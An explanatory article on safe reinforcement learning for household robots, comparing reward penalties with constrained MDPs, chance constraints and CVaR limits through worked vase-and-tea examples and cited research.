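# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: keeping agents from unacceptable actions in unstructured environments

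## How a reinforcement learner works, and why a home is a hard place for one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent must discover which actions bring reward without being shown the right ones, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. Researchers have used the method to train programs that beat the best human Go players and to control robots with many joints.

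A safety constraint is a limit on the agent's behaviour that is meant to hold however much reward the agent could earn by breaking it. Designers want such limits because the reward measures only what someone thought to include, and because an agent that learns by trial will eventually try something that does damage. These problems matter little in a computer game, but they become serious when the agent controls a machine in a place that wasn't set up for it, such as a home.

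### The cup, the table and the vase

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to carry cups from a kitchen counter to a dining table, and the shortest route passes a vase on a low stand. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) uses nearly the same task to explain how a current robot works, and divides it into locating the cup, grasping it, carrying it and setting it down.

Time is divided into short steps of, say, one second. At each step the world is in some *state*, which includes where the robot is, how its arm is bent, where the cup, table and vase are, and whether the gripper is holding anything. The robot takes an *action*, here a set of commands to its motors. The environment then changes to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*. Suppose the designer sets the reward to 1 on the step when the cup comes to rest on the table and to 0 on every other step.

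The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In symbols it is π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An *episode* is one run at the task. It starts with the robot at the counter and ends when the cup stands on the table or the time runs out, after which someone (or some piece of software) puts everything back for the next run. The *return* is the total reward collected over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

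G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent's whole objective is to make the expected return as large as possible. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 60 gives a return of 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55, and a delivery at step 40 gives about 0.68. Training therefore pushes the policy towards fast deliveries, which is what the designer wanted. But suppose that the 40-step route is the one that brushes the vase. The vase appears nowhere in the sum. A run that delivers the cup at step 40 and leaves the vase in pieces scores 0.68, and a careful detour scores 0.55. (The designer can subtract a penalty for breakages, though choosing its size is harder than it looks.)

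A problem of this kind is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A real robot almost never has such a state. Its cameras show only one side of the room, and what they showed a few seconds ago may no longer be true. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes the past event "the cup was grasped" from the present state "the cup is still held". A robot that treats the first as proof of the second may try to set down a cup it has already dropped.

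### Learning by trial

The robot learns to deliver cups by going round the same loop many thousands of times.

1. The robot observes the room and its own joints.
2. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent draws one.
3. The motors move, the room changes, and a reward arrives (usually 0).
4. The agent stores what it observed, what it did and what it received.
5. After an episode, or a batch of them, the learning algorithm adjusts the network, so that actions followed by a better return than usual become more probable and the others less so.
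6. The next episode starts with the adjusted policy.

At the start the network has not learned anything, so its actions are close to random. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, with the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. In its first hours the arm may flail and could hit anyone working nearby.

An agent still needs some randomness after its early flailing stops. If it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would settle on the first route that worked and never discover a better one. Trying other actions to learn what they might reveal is called *exploration*. In the simplest scheme, the agent usually takes the best-looking action, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. With ε = 0.05 and episodes of 60 steps, the robot makes about three random moves per delivery, or about 30,000 in ten thousand deliveries,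 and some of those happen next to the vase.

Exploratory actions are both useful and dangerous because the agent cannot yet predict their results. Suppose the robot has never swung a full cup to the left while rolling forward. The move might save two seconds or it might knock the vase off its stand, and the agent cannot tell which from its stored experience. One attempt would not settle the question, because floors slip and grips vary, so the same command has different results on different days. If the swing knocks the vase over once in fifty attempts, then twenty attempts will pass without an accident about two times in three, and the agent would then have misleading evidence that the move is safe.

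Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a natural consequence of trial and error. Engineers usually avoid the problem by training in a simulator, where a broken vase does no harm. The three noted that most of the method's successes had come from simulation, but they expected training to move into the real world because simulators reproduce people and complicated surroundings badly. Much training still happens in simulation in 2026, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* credits it with agile walking and whole-body control of humanoid robots. The same paper says simulators may poorly reproduce materials that deform, parts that wear and fluids that move, and adds that motor strength and battery voltage drift on a real machine, so practice with a simulated cup of tea may not prepare a robot well for a real one.

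Many newer robots skip the early stage of random movement because their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into an image encoder, a language model and a decoder that produces the motor commands. Engineers train most VLA models to imitate human demonstrations, and can then train them further by reinforcement.

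### A factory cell and a home

An *unstructured environment* is one whose layout, contents and occupants nobody has fixed in advance to suit the robot. In a factory cell, by contrast, the arm is bolted to the floor, parts arrive in the same position and orientation under the same lighting, and a fence keeps people out. OpenAI points out that crude physical measures protect people well enough there, such as putting a barrier around the arm or cutting the power whenever someone comes close. These measures work because the cell's designer can list beforehand nearly everything that will be within the arm's reach. They mostly fail in a home because a robot that shut down whenever someone came near could rarely do tasks such as bringing a person a cup.

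Objects in a home move often, so a route that avoided a vase yesterday may hit it today. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) simulates households with 76 to 104 objects each. Between 52 and 74 of those objects move at some point, and together they make 106 to 213 moves a day, or about one every seven to fourteen minutes around the clock. These numbers come from a simulator's rules, and real families will differ, but the scale seems believable.

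*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists pets, visitors and mobility aids among the difficulties of private homes, along with light that changes through the day, uneven floors, steps, cluttered surfaces and narrow corridors. Noise also makes speech recognition less reliable, so a robot may miss a shouted "stop". Residential care homes fall between factories and private houses. Their layouts are more standard than those of private houses, but staff still move chairs and equipment, and work differently from one shift to the next. A robot's success at one level of disorder doesn't show that it can handle more.

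Objects also differ in how they can harm people, and a camera does not always show the difference. An empty cup and a cup of hot tea look much alike from the side. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog. The requirement not to spill it on anyone is simple, but what the robot must do to meet it changes when a chair moves into the planned path or the floor has less grip than expected.

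The last difference is what happens after a mistake. In the formal model, every episode ends with a return to the start. This is easy to arrange for a program that works inside a computer, since engineers can copy the environment, run it many times and restore it at will. The physical world has "no simple reset mechanism", as Tsai and colleagues put it, and cancelling a task or switching to another does not undo what the robot has already done. Li and colleagues contrast physical injury, which no filter can undo, with harmful text, which a filter can catch before anyone reads it.

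Without a reset, the household loses the vase. This also violates the theory's assumption that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In a real kitchen, the next delivery begins with shards and a puddle on the floor, and the robot may never have encountered a wet floor in training.

### The lamp and the pitcher

A robot can cause damage without hitting things or spilling on them, so keeping its arm a safe distance from fragile objects is not enough. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a household robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before. It plans a path that keeps its arm from hitting anything, lifts the lamp and carries it off. The cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table. The robot never touches the pitcher, and a check on the clearance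 between arm and pitcher would have detected no problem at any point.

The problem here is that the robot's state can omit the cord. If the state records only object positions, two tables with the lamp and pitcher in the same places are the same state, even if the cord runs free on one and passes through the pitcher's handle on the other. The policy must then treat them alike, although moving the lamp is safe on one and breaks the pitcher on the other. More training does not fix this while the state omits the cord. An agent that moves a hundred lamps without incident and then breaks a pitcher cannot tell what was different about the last lamp, so it can learn only that moving lamps occasionally goes wrong.

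Tsai and colleagues propose a test based on this pair that keeps the request and the positions fixed, varies only the routing of the cord, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes. They distinguish two ways to fail. The robot may not detect the cord, or it may represent the cord correctly and still pull the pitcher down, either because it mispredicts the effect of the pull or because its prediction doesn't restrict what the arm does. If the cord is hidden behind the handle, they want the robot to look from another side or ask its owner before it moves anything. If the robot ends up leaving the lamp where it is, it has failed at its task, but they count keeping the pitcher safe as a separate success.

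The case is hypothetical and isn't evidence of how often such accidents happen. But it shows that "do not touch fragile things" and "do not break fragile things" are different requirements. People care about the second, which depends on facts about strings, liquids, balance and weight that a distance check leaves out.

### Harm while learning, and harm afterwards

A robot can break a vase during training or afterwards, in somebody's living room, and the two should be counted separately. Two robots might learn the same careful policy even though one broke two vases during training and the other two hundred. Testing only the finished policies would miss this difference. Ray and colleagues hold that some errors, above all injury to people, are unacceptable even during exploration. They therefore recommend measuring unsafe events both for the final policy and as a rate per step over the whole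 of training. They admit that the rate is imperfect, since a very long run can have a low average even if many unsafe events happened early on.

Training entirely in a simulator eliminates the first kind of harm but not the second, because the finished policy then runs in a home that differs from the simulated one in ways nobody measured. A robot that keeps learning after its owner unpacks it can cause both kinds of harm at once.

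A safety requirement can express a *preference* or a *limit*. A household prefers less noise, for example, but will accept a little more to get tea sooner. A sum of rewards expresses preferences well, because any quantity in the sum can make up for any other. A limit is a point beyond which an outcome, such as scalding a child, is unacceptable no matter how much tea the agent delivers on time.

Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which more caution no longer makes the system usefully safer. If passing the vase at half a metre is safe, passing it at two metres adds no useful safety and delays the tea. People have to decide where that point lies, and it need not be zero incidents. A family might accept one knock against a table leg per week but no burns.

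## Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

The robot in the last section broke the vase because the vase did not appear in its reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a similar accident, in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the quickest way across is through the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. They write that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others.

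If the reward leaves out the vase, the agent is indifferent to it and will break it for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be mostly bad, because the room may already be the way people want it before the robot arrives.

The obvious way to stop a robot from breaking a vase is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the vase breaks. Amodei and colleagues accept this for a vase that the designer has thought of. But the robot could do harm in many other ways, such as by shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise them all. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

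The designer has to name the harms and decide how much each one counts. Deciding how much each counts is difficult even when the list of harms is complete.

### The price of a vase

Suppose the designer has thought of the vase and subtracts a penalty p each time it breaks. All the numbers in this example are imaginary. The robot can take a short route worth 10, on which it breaks the vase in 2% of trips, or a long route worth 4, on which it breaks the vase in 0.1% of trips. It can also stay where it is, which is worth 0 and breaks nothing. The expected returns are:

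- short route: 10 − 0.02p
- long route: 4 − 0.001p
- staying put: 0

The robot chooses the option with the highest expected return. The two routes have equal expected returns when 6 = 0.019p, which gives a p of about 316, and the long route's expected return falls below 0 when p exceeds 4,000. The robot therefore takes the short route if p is below 316, takes the long route if p is between 316 and 4,000, and does not deliver the cup if p is above 4,000.

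Now the manufacturer sells the same robot to a second household, where the long route takes more time and is worth only 2.

| Penalty p | Short route, both homes | Long route, first home | Choice, first home | Long route, second home | Choice, second home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | short | 2 | short |
| 100 | 8 | 3.9 | short | 1.9 | short |
| 350 | 3 | 3.65 | long | 1.65 | short |
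| 1,000 | −10 | 3 | long | 1 | long |
| 5,000 | −90 | −1 | stay put | −3 | stay put |

In the second home, the robot takes the safer route only if the penalty exceeds 8/0.019, or about 421. The penalty of 350 that protected the vase in the first home is too low here, so the robot takes the short route, even though nobody decided that this family's vases mattered less. Breakages rise from one trip in a thousand to one in fifty, which at twenty trips a day is a vase every two or three days.

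A penalty of 1,000 would have worked in both homes, but in a third home, where the long route is worth 0.9, it would leave the robot standing at the counter. To find one penalty that suits every home, the designer would need to know every home in advance, and such a penalty might not exist. Limiting the outcome instead avoids this problem. Under a limit of one breakage per thousand trips, the robot would take the long route in all three homes.

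OpenAI compared a fixed penalty with a constraint using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

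### Penalties that researchers have used

Designers of driving agents often set penalties by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest safety term as a manually chosen negative number if the car collides and zero otherwise. A near miss therefore scores the same as a drive with plenty of room. Some designs increase the penalty with the car's speed at impact.

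The weights in a reward can favor surprisingly risky behavior. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) subtracts 5 for a collision and adds 10 for reaching the destination, along with rewards for progress and speed. If we count only the first two terms and assume that a parked car gets no reward, a drive that crashes with probability q and otherwise reaches the destination has an expected reward of 10(1 − q) − 5q. This is positive whenever q is below two thirds, so a drive with a 60% chance of crashing scores higher than staying parked. The car may well have other safeguards, but the collision penalty is a weak one.

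Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this kind of arithmetic systematically in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, nine of which allowed the calculation. For each of the nine, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total reward. The researchers then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would score it below a parked car. Even the strictest allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

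These results are old and don't describe the cars now on the road, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, to which road standards do not apply. How the researchers chose their weights may explain the results better than inexperience does, since most of the papers came from leading conferences and journals. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues about their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive to their satisfaction. A weight found this way reflects what helped one algorithm learn in one setting, and it can be chosen without anyone considering how bad a crash is.

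### From a requirement to a weight

Ray and colleagues argue that the difficulty is general, because a designer cannot tell before running the learning algorithm which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

The 316 above was easy to calculate because the example included a breakage rate for each route. A real designer doesn't have these rates before training, because they depend on how the trained robot moves. The designer can only pick a weight, train the robot, count the breakages, change the weight and train again.

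The check that Knox and colleagues use can catch absurd penalty weights in advance, but it doesn't find the right one. With a penalty of p, a trip worth 10 beats staying put whenever its breakage risk is below 10/p, so a penalty of 350 allows risks of up to about 2.9%. To rule out every trip of this value with a risk above 0.1%, the designer needs p = 10,000. With that penalty, the long route is worth −6 and the robot stays at the counter.

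Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties across deep learning. In one example, a designer wants a neural network to use only half of its connections, and finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average between about 50% and 54%. The six largest raised it to 75% or more, and the one that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the weight during training. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that met the requirement. These tasks are small and involve no robot, but a robot's training runs are longer, and it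 may break things each time a badly chosen weight is tried.

### Outcomes that no penalty selects

Sometimes no weight gives the desired result. Suppose the first home also has a middle route, worth 6, on which the robot breaks the vase in 1% of trips, and the household accepts one breakage per hundred trips. Of the three routes, the household should prefer the middle one, which stays within the limit and is worth more than the long one. But no penalty makes the robot take it. At p = 316, the short and long routes are each worth about 3.7 after the penalty, and the middle route only 2.8. With a lower penalty the robot takes the short route, and with a higher one it takes the long route.

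Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a small problem with one variable, where every weight leads to either a violation or needless caution. This happens because, when we plot each option's value against its breakage rate, a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the plot. The middle route lies below the straight line joining the short route to the long one, so no weight selects it.

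A robot can do better still by choosing at random, taking the short route on 47% of trips and the long route on the rest. It then breaks the vase on about 1% of trips and earns 6.8 on average. A fixed penalty does not lead the robot to this policy either. At the tie point, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected return, including always taking the short route, so maximising return does not single out the 47% mixture.

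In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises return subject to limits on one or more costs. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the ideal penalty weight would solve such a problem a "scalarization fallacy". He points out that the best policy under a limit may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary problem with one reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

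He also notes that engineers find randomised decisions hard to defend because they raise questions of accountability. A family might reasonably object to a robot that decides at random whether to risk breaking their vase. The middle route is the sensible choice for that family, but an agent trained with a penalty won't choose it.

### The case of a zero limit

Penalties do better when the requirement is that something must never happen. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies the common practice of penalising failures and shows that there is always a finite penalty large enough to make the optimal behaviour safe. It also shows that larger penalties do not make that behaviour any less optimal. Designers often cannot compute the smallest penalty that works, but this matters less if they can safely use a larger one.

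A large enough penalty would work in the kitchen example if there were a fourth route, worth 3, on which the robot never broke anything. The robot would then choose that route under any penalty above 1,000, however large.

Few routes through a real home carry zero risk. If none does, a huge penalty makes the robot stand still, so it obeys the rule but delivers no tea. A household that can accept a small risk wants the most useful behaviour within that limit, which a huge penalty does not provide.

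### Breakages before the policy is finished

The arithmetic so far applies to a robot that has finished learning. Ray and colleagues also argue that if the agent must be safe throughout training, a fixed trade-off does not meet that requirement, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

The robot learns from the penalty p only by incurring it, so p has no effect on the robot's experience until the first vase breaks.

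A robot is also clumsier early in training. Suppose it then breaks the vase in 5% of trips even on the long route. With the penalty at 350, that route is worth −13.5, so the robot does best to stand still, which gives it no practice. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for cars and suggest that designers could start with a low weight on collisions and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That may solve the learning problem, but it penalizes each collision least when the car is crashing most, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

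Ray and colleagues say that constraints resolve both of the problems they raise. For safety during training, they note that this depends on the agent also satisfying the constraints while it explores. They acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how an agent can explore acceptably. Their argument does count against the fixed penalty, but a limit on the final policy alone would not protect the household any better during training, because safe exploration needs separate methods.

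### Could one reward express everything?

Many researchers would dispute that safety needs anything besides a reward. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, a safety limit is part of some larger reward that nobody has managed to write down, and penalties fail only because designers pick bad ones.

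Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, puts it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made this precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories. Under some assumptions about how to compare policies, they prove that a reward which depends only on the agent's latest experience can represent the goal if, and only if, the preferences obey five axioms:

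- *Completeness.* Of any two options, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
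- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms of rational choice, and the fifth is new. Bowling and colleagues use a small abstract environment to show that a goal with a limit can violate independence and continuity, but the kitchen example works just as well.

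The household that accepts one breakage per hundred trips prefers the long route to the short one, because the short one exceeds the limit. Now suppose someone tosses a coin before every order and the robot stays put on tails. The short route, taken only on heads, now breaks the vase in 1% of orders, which is within the limit, and is worth 5 on average, while the long route is worth 2. The household now prefers the short route, although the coin made neither route safer, so its preferences violate independence.

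A defender of the reward hypothesis can argue, with some justification, that the household made the mistake here. It is odd that a robot should be allowed to act recklessly because it sometimes does nothing. This happens because the limit is placed on an average, and other kinds of limit work differently.

Someone who holds that no gain in speed could justify any chance of scalding a child, however small, has preferences that violate continuity, so no finite penalty can represent them. Yet any parent who carries tea through a room with a child in it accepts some such chance. Perhaps these parents do trade some risk for speed, even if they would hate to say how much.

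Other researchers take the axioms as evidence that rewards are too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable and commensurable, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent should do. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be formulated with a stationary reward, one that does not change over time. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints, but adds that methods built for a single reward remain useful, provided an algorithm keeps readjusting the weights while the policy learns.

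The dispute has limited practical importance for a designer. Even if the hypothesis is true and a single reward captures everything the household wants, the designer still doesn't know the exact penalty it assigns to breaking the vase. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from preferences that obey the axioms, but someone would first have to supply those preferences, including the one between a one-in-a-million chance of a scald and a minute's delay. Ray and colleagues reason that if rewards can express any goal, then cost functions, which have the same mathematical form, can express a vast range of limits.

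The better reasons for constraints are practical. A family can decide whether one breakage per thousand trips is acceptable and can count breakages to see whether the robot complies, but it has no similar way to judge whether 350 is the right penalty. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints improve accountability, because raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. For a mere preference, such as less noise, they think a penalty is often more natural, because a limit would set a sharp cutoff where nobody sees one.

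### Whether constraints only move the problem

None of this helps with a harm that nobody has named, because a constraint needs a cost function that records unsafe events, and people have to specify that function too. If it omits the vase, the constraint does not protect it. Ray and colleagues themselves report the criticism that constrained learning simply moves the problem of alignment, which is to make an agent behave as its users intend, from the reward to the cost.

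*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, makes the related point that spelling out every safety constraint is laborious and brittle, and is unlikely to generalise well. For example, a cost function that counts contact between the robot's arm and glassware would have missed the accident with the lamp and the pitcher.

Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function, so a designer who uses constraints need not write every rule by hand. They also conjecture that it helps to specify what an agent should do separately from what it should not do. A reward for assembling widgets may not help much with assembling doodads, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2016, pointing out that a painting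 robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

The first part of the reply shows only that constraints are compatible with learning from people. A learned cost function can leave out the pitcher, just as a learned reward can.

The point about transfer is stronger, and the penalty arithmetic supports it. Changing the value of one route moved the switching point from 316 to 421, and a new task changes the value of everything the robot might do. A designer who relies on penalties has to reset the penalty for breaking a vase for laundry, and again for vacuuming, while a limit on breakages can stay the same. This also makes it worthwhile to define the harm carefully, since one good definition of a breakage can be used for a hundred tasks, and a mistake found in one task can be corrected for all of them.

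Still, the rule "do not strike a human" transfers more easily than the software that detects a strike. In a factory, almost any firm contact between the robot arm and a person is a fault. A home robot that helps someone out of a chair has to press against their back. The factory's detector would treat that as a strike, so the robot would refuse to help, while a much looser detector might miss a shove. Ray and colleagues presented their claim about transfer as a conjecture, and their Safety Gym experiments compared training algorithms but did not test that claim. When OpenAI released the environments, it listed safe transfer among the problems it still wanted to investigate.

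## Ways of writing a safety requirement as a constraint

A family's limit of one breakage per thousand trips can be interpreted in more than one way. They may mean an average, so that a month with few breakages can offset a day with many. They may also want to rule out any day when the robot pulls down a whole shelf of glasses. The designer has to choose one mathematical definition before training starts, and a policy that is acceptable under one definition may be unacceptable under another.

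### The constrained Markov decision process

Most researchers start from the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of the ordinary decision problem and adds a cost, which the agent receives at every step alongside the reward. The problem is to

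maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, with later costs discounted by the same factor γ:

J_c(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

- c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at each step, which depend on the state and the action.
- E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. Episodes differ because floors slip and because the policy itself may choose at random.
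- d is the cost limit, a number that people choose.

A policy that stays within the limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must then stay within every limit.

The cost can be very simple. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues set the default cost to 1 on steps when the robot does something unsafe and 0 on all others. Touching or moving a vase counts as unsafe, whether or not it would break.

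Discounting makes sense for rewards, but it makes costs count for less the later they occur. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks at step 60 counts as only 0.55 of a vase. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that limits in this field usually apply to the undiscounted total. If C is that total for a single episode, the limit above becomes E[C] ≤ d.

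The best feasible policy may have to choose at random, like the robot that took the short route on 47% of its trips. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with M limits has any feasible policy, it has an optimal one that uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With one limit, the robot has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state, such as where the short and long routes split.

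### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 each time the robot bumps into furniture and 100 each time it scalds someone. Policy A bumps a table leg once per delivery but never scalds anyone. Policy B never touches the furniture but scalds someone with hot tea in 1% of deliveries. Both policies have an average cost of 1 per delivery.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
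|---|---|---|
| Average cost is at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Cost reaches 10 in at most 0.5% of episodes | 0%, passes | 1%, fails |
| Worst 1% of episodes average at most 10 | 1, passes | 100, fails |
| No single step costs more than 1 | 1, passes | 100, fails |
| Total cost never exceeds 10 | 1, passes | 100, fails |

Under the limit on the average, the two policies are equally acceptable, so training should favour whichever delivers tea faster. At twenty deliveries a day, policy B scalds someone about every five days. *SteinGate* (2026) criticises limits on the average because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add that the optimal policy under such a limit may occasionally cause disasters and be needlessly cautious the rest of the time.

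Part of the problem comes from adding knocks and scalds together in one cost. If the designer gives scalds their own cost and limits them to one in a million deliveries, the constraint excludes policy B, even though it still limits only an average. But separate costs do not help when a single kind of harm varies in severity, as breakages do, from a broken glass to a fallen shelf.

An average is also hard to check. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measuring an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many episodes. A short test of policy B may include no scalds, which would put its estimated average cost at zero. The same paper guarantees that "with high probability" its learning procedure produces policies whose average cost is within the limit, but this doesn't tell us how likely a particular delivery is to go well.

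### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode turns out badly. The requirement that cost reaches 10 in at most 0.5% of episodes is

P(C ≥ 10) ≤ 0.005

where P is the probability over episodes. A family can understand such a limit easily, but it ignores how bad the bad episodes are. A policy that incurs a cost of 10,000 in 0.4% of episodes passes, although its average cost is 40.

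A common variant does without a total. The designer marks certain states as unsafe and limits the probability that the robot enters any of them at any point in the episode:

P(the state is unsafe at one or more steps) ≤ δ

This is a *joint* chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same constraint as a requirement that the robot stay among the permitted states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

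A joint constraint, which limits the probability that any violation occurs during an episode, can reward deliberate harm. Suppose a household tolerates a broken vase in 1% of deliveries, and a careful robot would break one by accident in 0.4%. If driving straight through the vase saves time, the optimal policy will break vases on purpose until the total reaches 1%. Once a vase has broken, the delivery counts as a violation whatever happens next, so the constraint gives the robot no reason to protect a second vase.

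*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that controllers do force violations in this way when doing so lowers the task cost. It proposes keeping the limit but optimising performance only over the episodes that stay safe, so that an unsafe shortcut brings no benefit. In the simplest test environment, the standard controller had a lower average task cost over all runs, 9.84 against 12.53. Among the safe runs, however, the new controller had a lower task cost in all four reported comparisons when the researchers computed it by dynamic programming, which needs a complete model of the environment. When they trained it by reinforcement learning, it beat the standard controller in only one of the four, so the improved objective did not reliably lead to a better learned policy.

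### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, where the designer decides what fraction counts as the worst. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) requires CVaR to be at most a chosen limit and gives this definition:

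CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over u of { u + E[(C − u)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here (C − u)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds u, or 0 if it does not, and 1 − α is the fraction of episodes counted as the worst. The formula's value is the smallest result over all possible thresholds u.

For policy B and the worst 5% of episodes, α is 0.95 and the smallest result comes from u = 0. The average excess over 0 is 1, and dividing by 0.05 gives 20. A direct count agrees, since the worst 5% consists of 1% of episodes at a cost of 100 and 4% at a cost of 0. For the worst 1% the answer is 100, and for all episodes it is 1, the ordinary average. (Some authors write α for the worst fraction itself, so a CVaR "at 0.05" in one paper can be a CVaR "at 0.95" in another.)

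CVaR is still an average, though, so it too dilutes harms much rarer than the chosen fraction. A limit of 10 on the average over the worst 1% of episodes allows a policy to scald someone in one delivery out of a thousand, or about once every fifty days.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related quantity. They fix a budget b and limit the average amount by which episodes exceed it:

E[(C − b)⁺] ≤ 0

With a budget of 10, policy A has an average excess of 0 and policy B has one of 0.9. Cost below the budget does not reduce the average excess, so low-cost deliveries cannot make up for a high-cost one. In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. With a limit only on the average cost, the car's mean cost was 24.4, but 36% of episodes went over the budget, and those episodes had a mean cost of 46. With a limit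 on the excess instead, 9% of episodes went over, with a mean cost of about 31. The return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

*SteinGate* generalises these constraints by limiting E[h(C)], where the designer chooses the function h that converts total cost C into risk. If h(C) = C, the constraint limits the average cost. If h is 1 when C is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, it is the chance constraint. *SteinGate* uses a smooth h, which also gives a learning algorithm a signal that a cost of 11 is closer to acceptable than a cost of 90.

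Kushwaha and colleagues list the variance of the cost as another quantity to limit, for example to make a car's ride more comfortable. Limiting variance alone would be a poor safety constraint, because the cost has zero variance when a robot scalds someone on every delivery.

### Limits at every step, and limits without exceptions

A total is the wrong quantity for some harms. A glass breaks if the gripper squeezes too hard once, however gently it held the glass before. The designer can then limit every step separately:

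c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d for every step t

The cost here can be a measurement, such as grip force or the tilt of a full cup. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque, drone altitude and drug dosage as examples. The limit can also change as the robot moves. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this to a speed limit that varies along a road. A home robot might have a lower maximum speed in a room with people.

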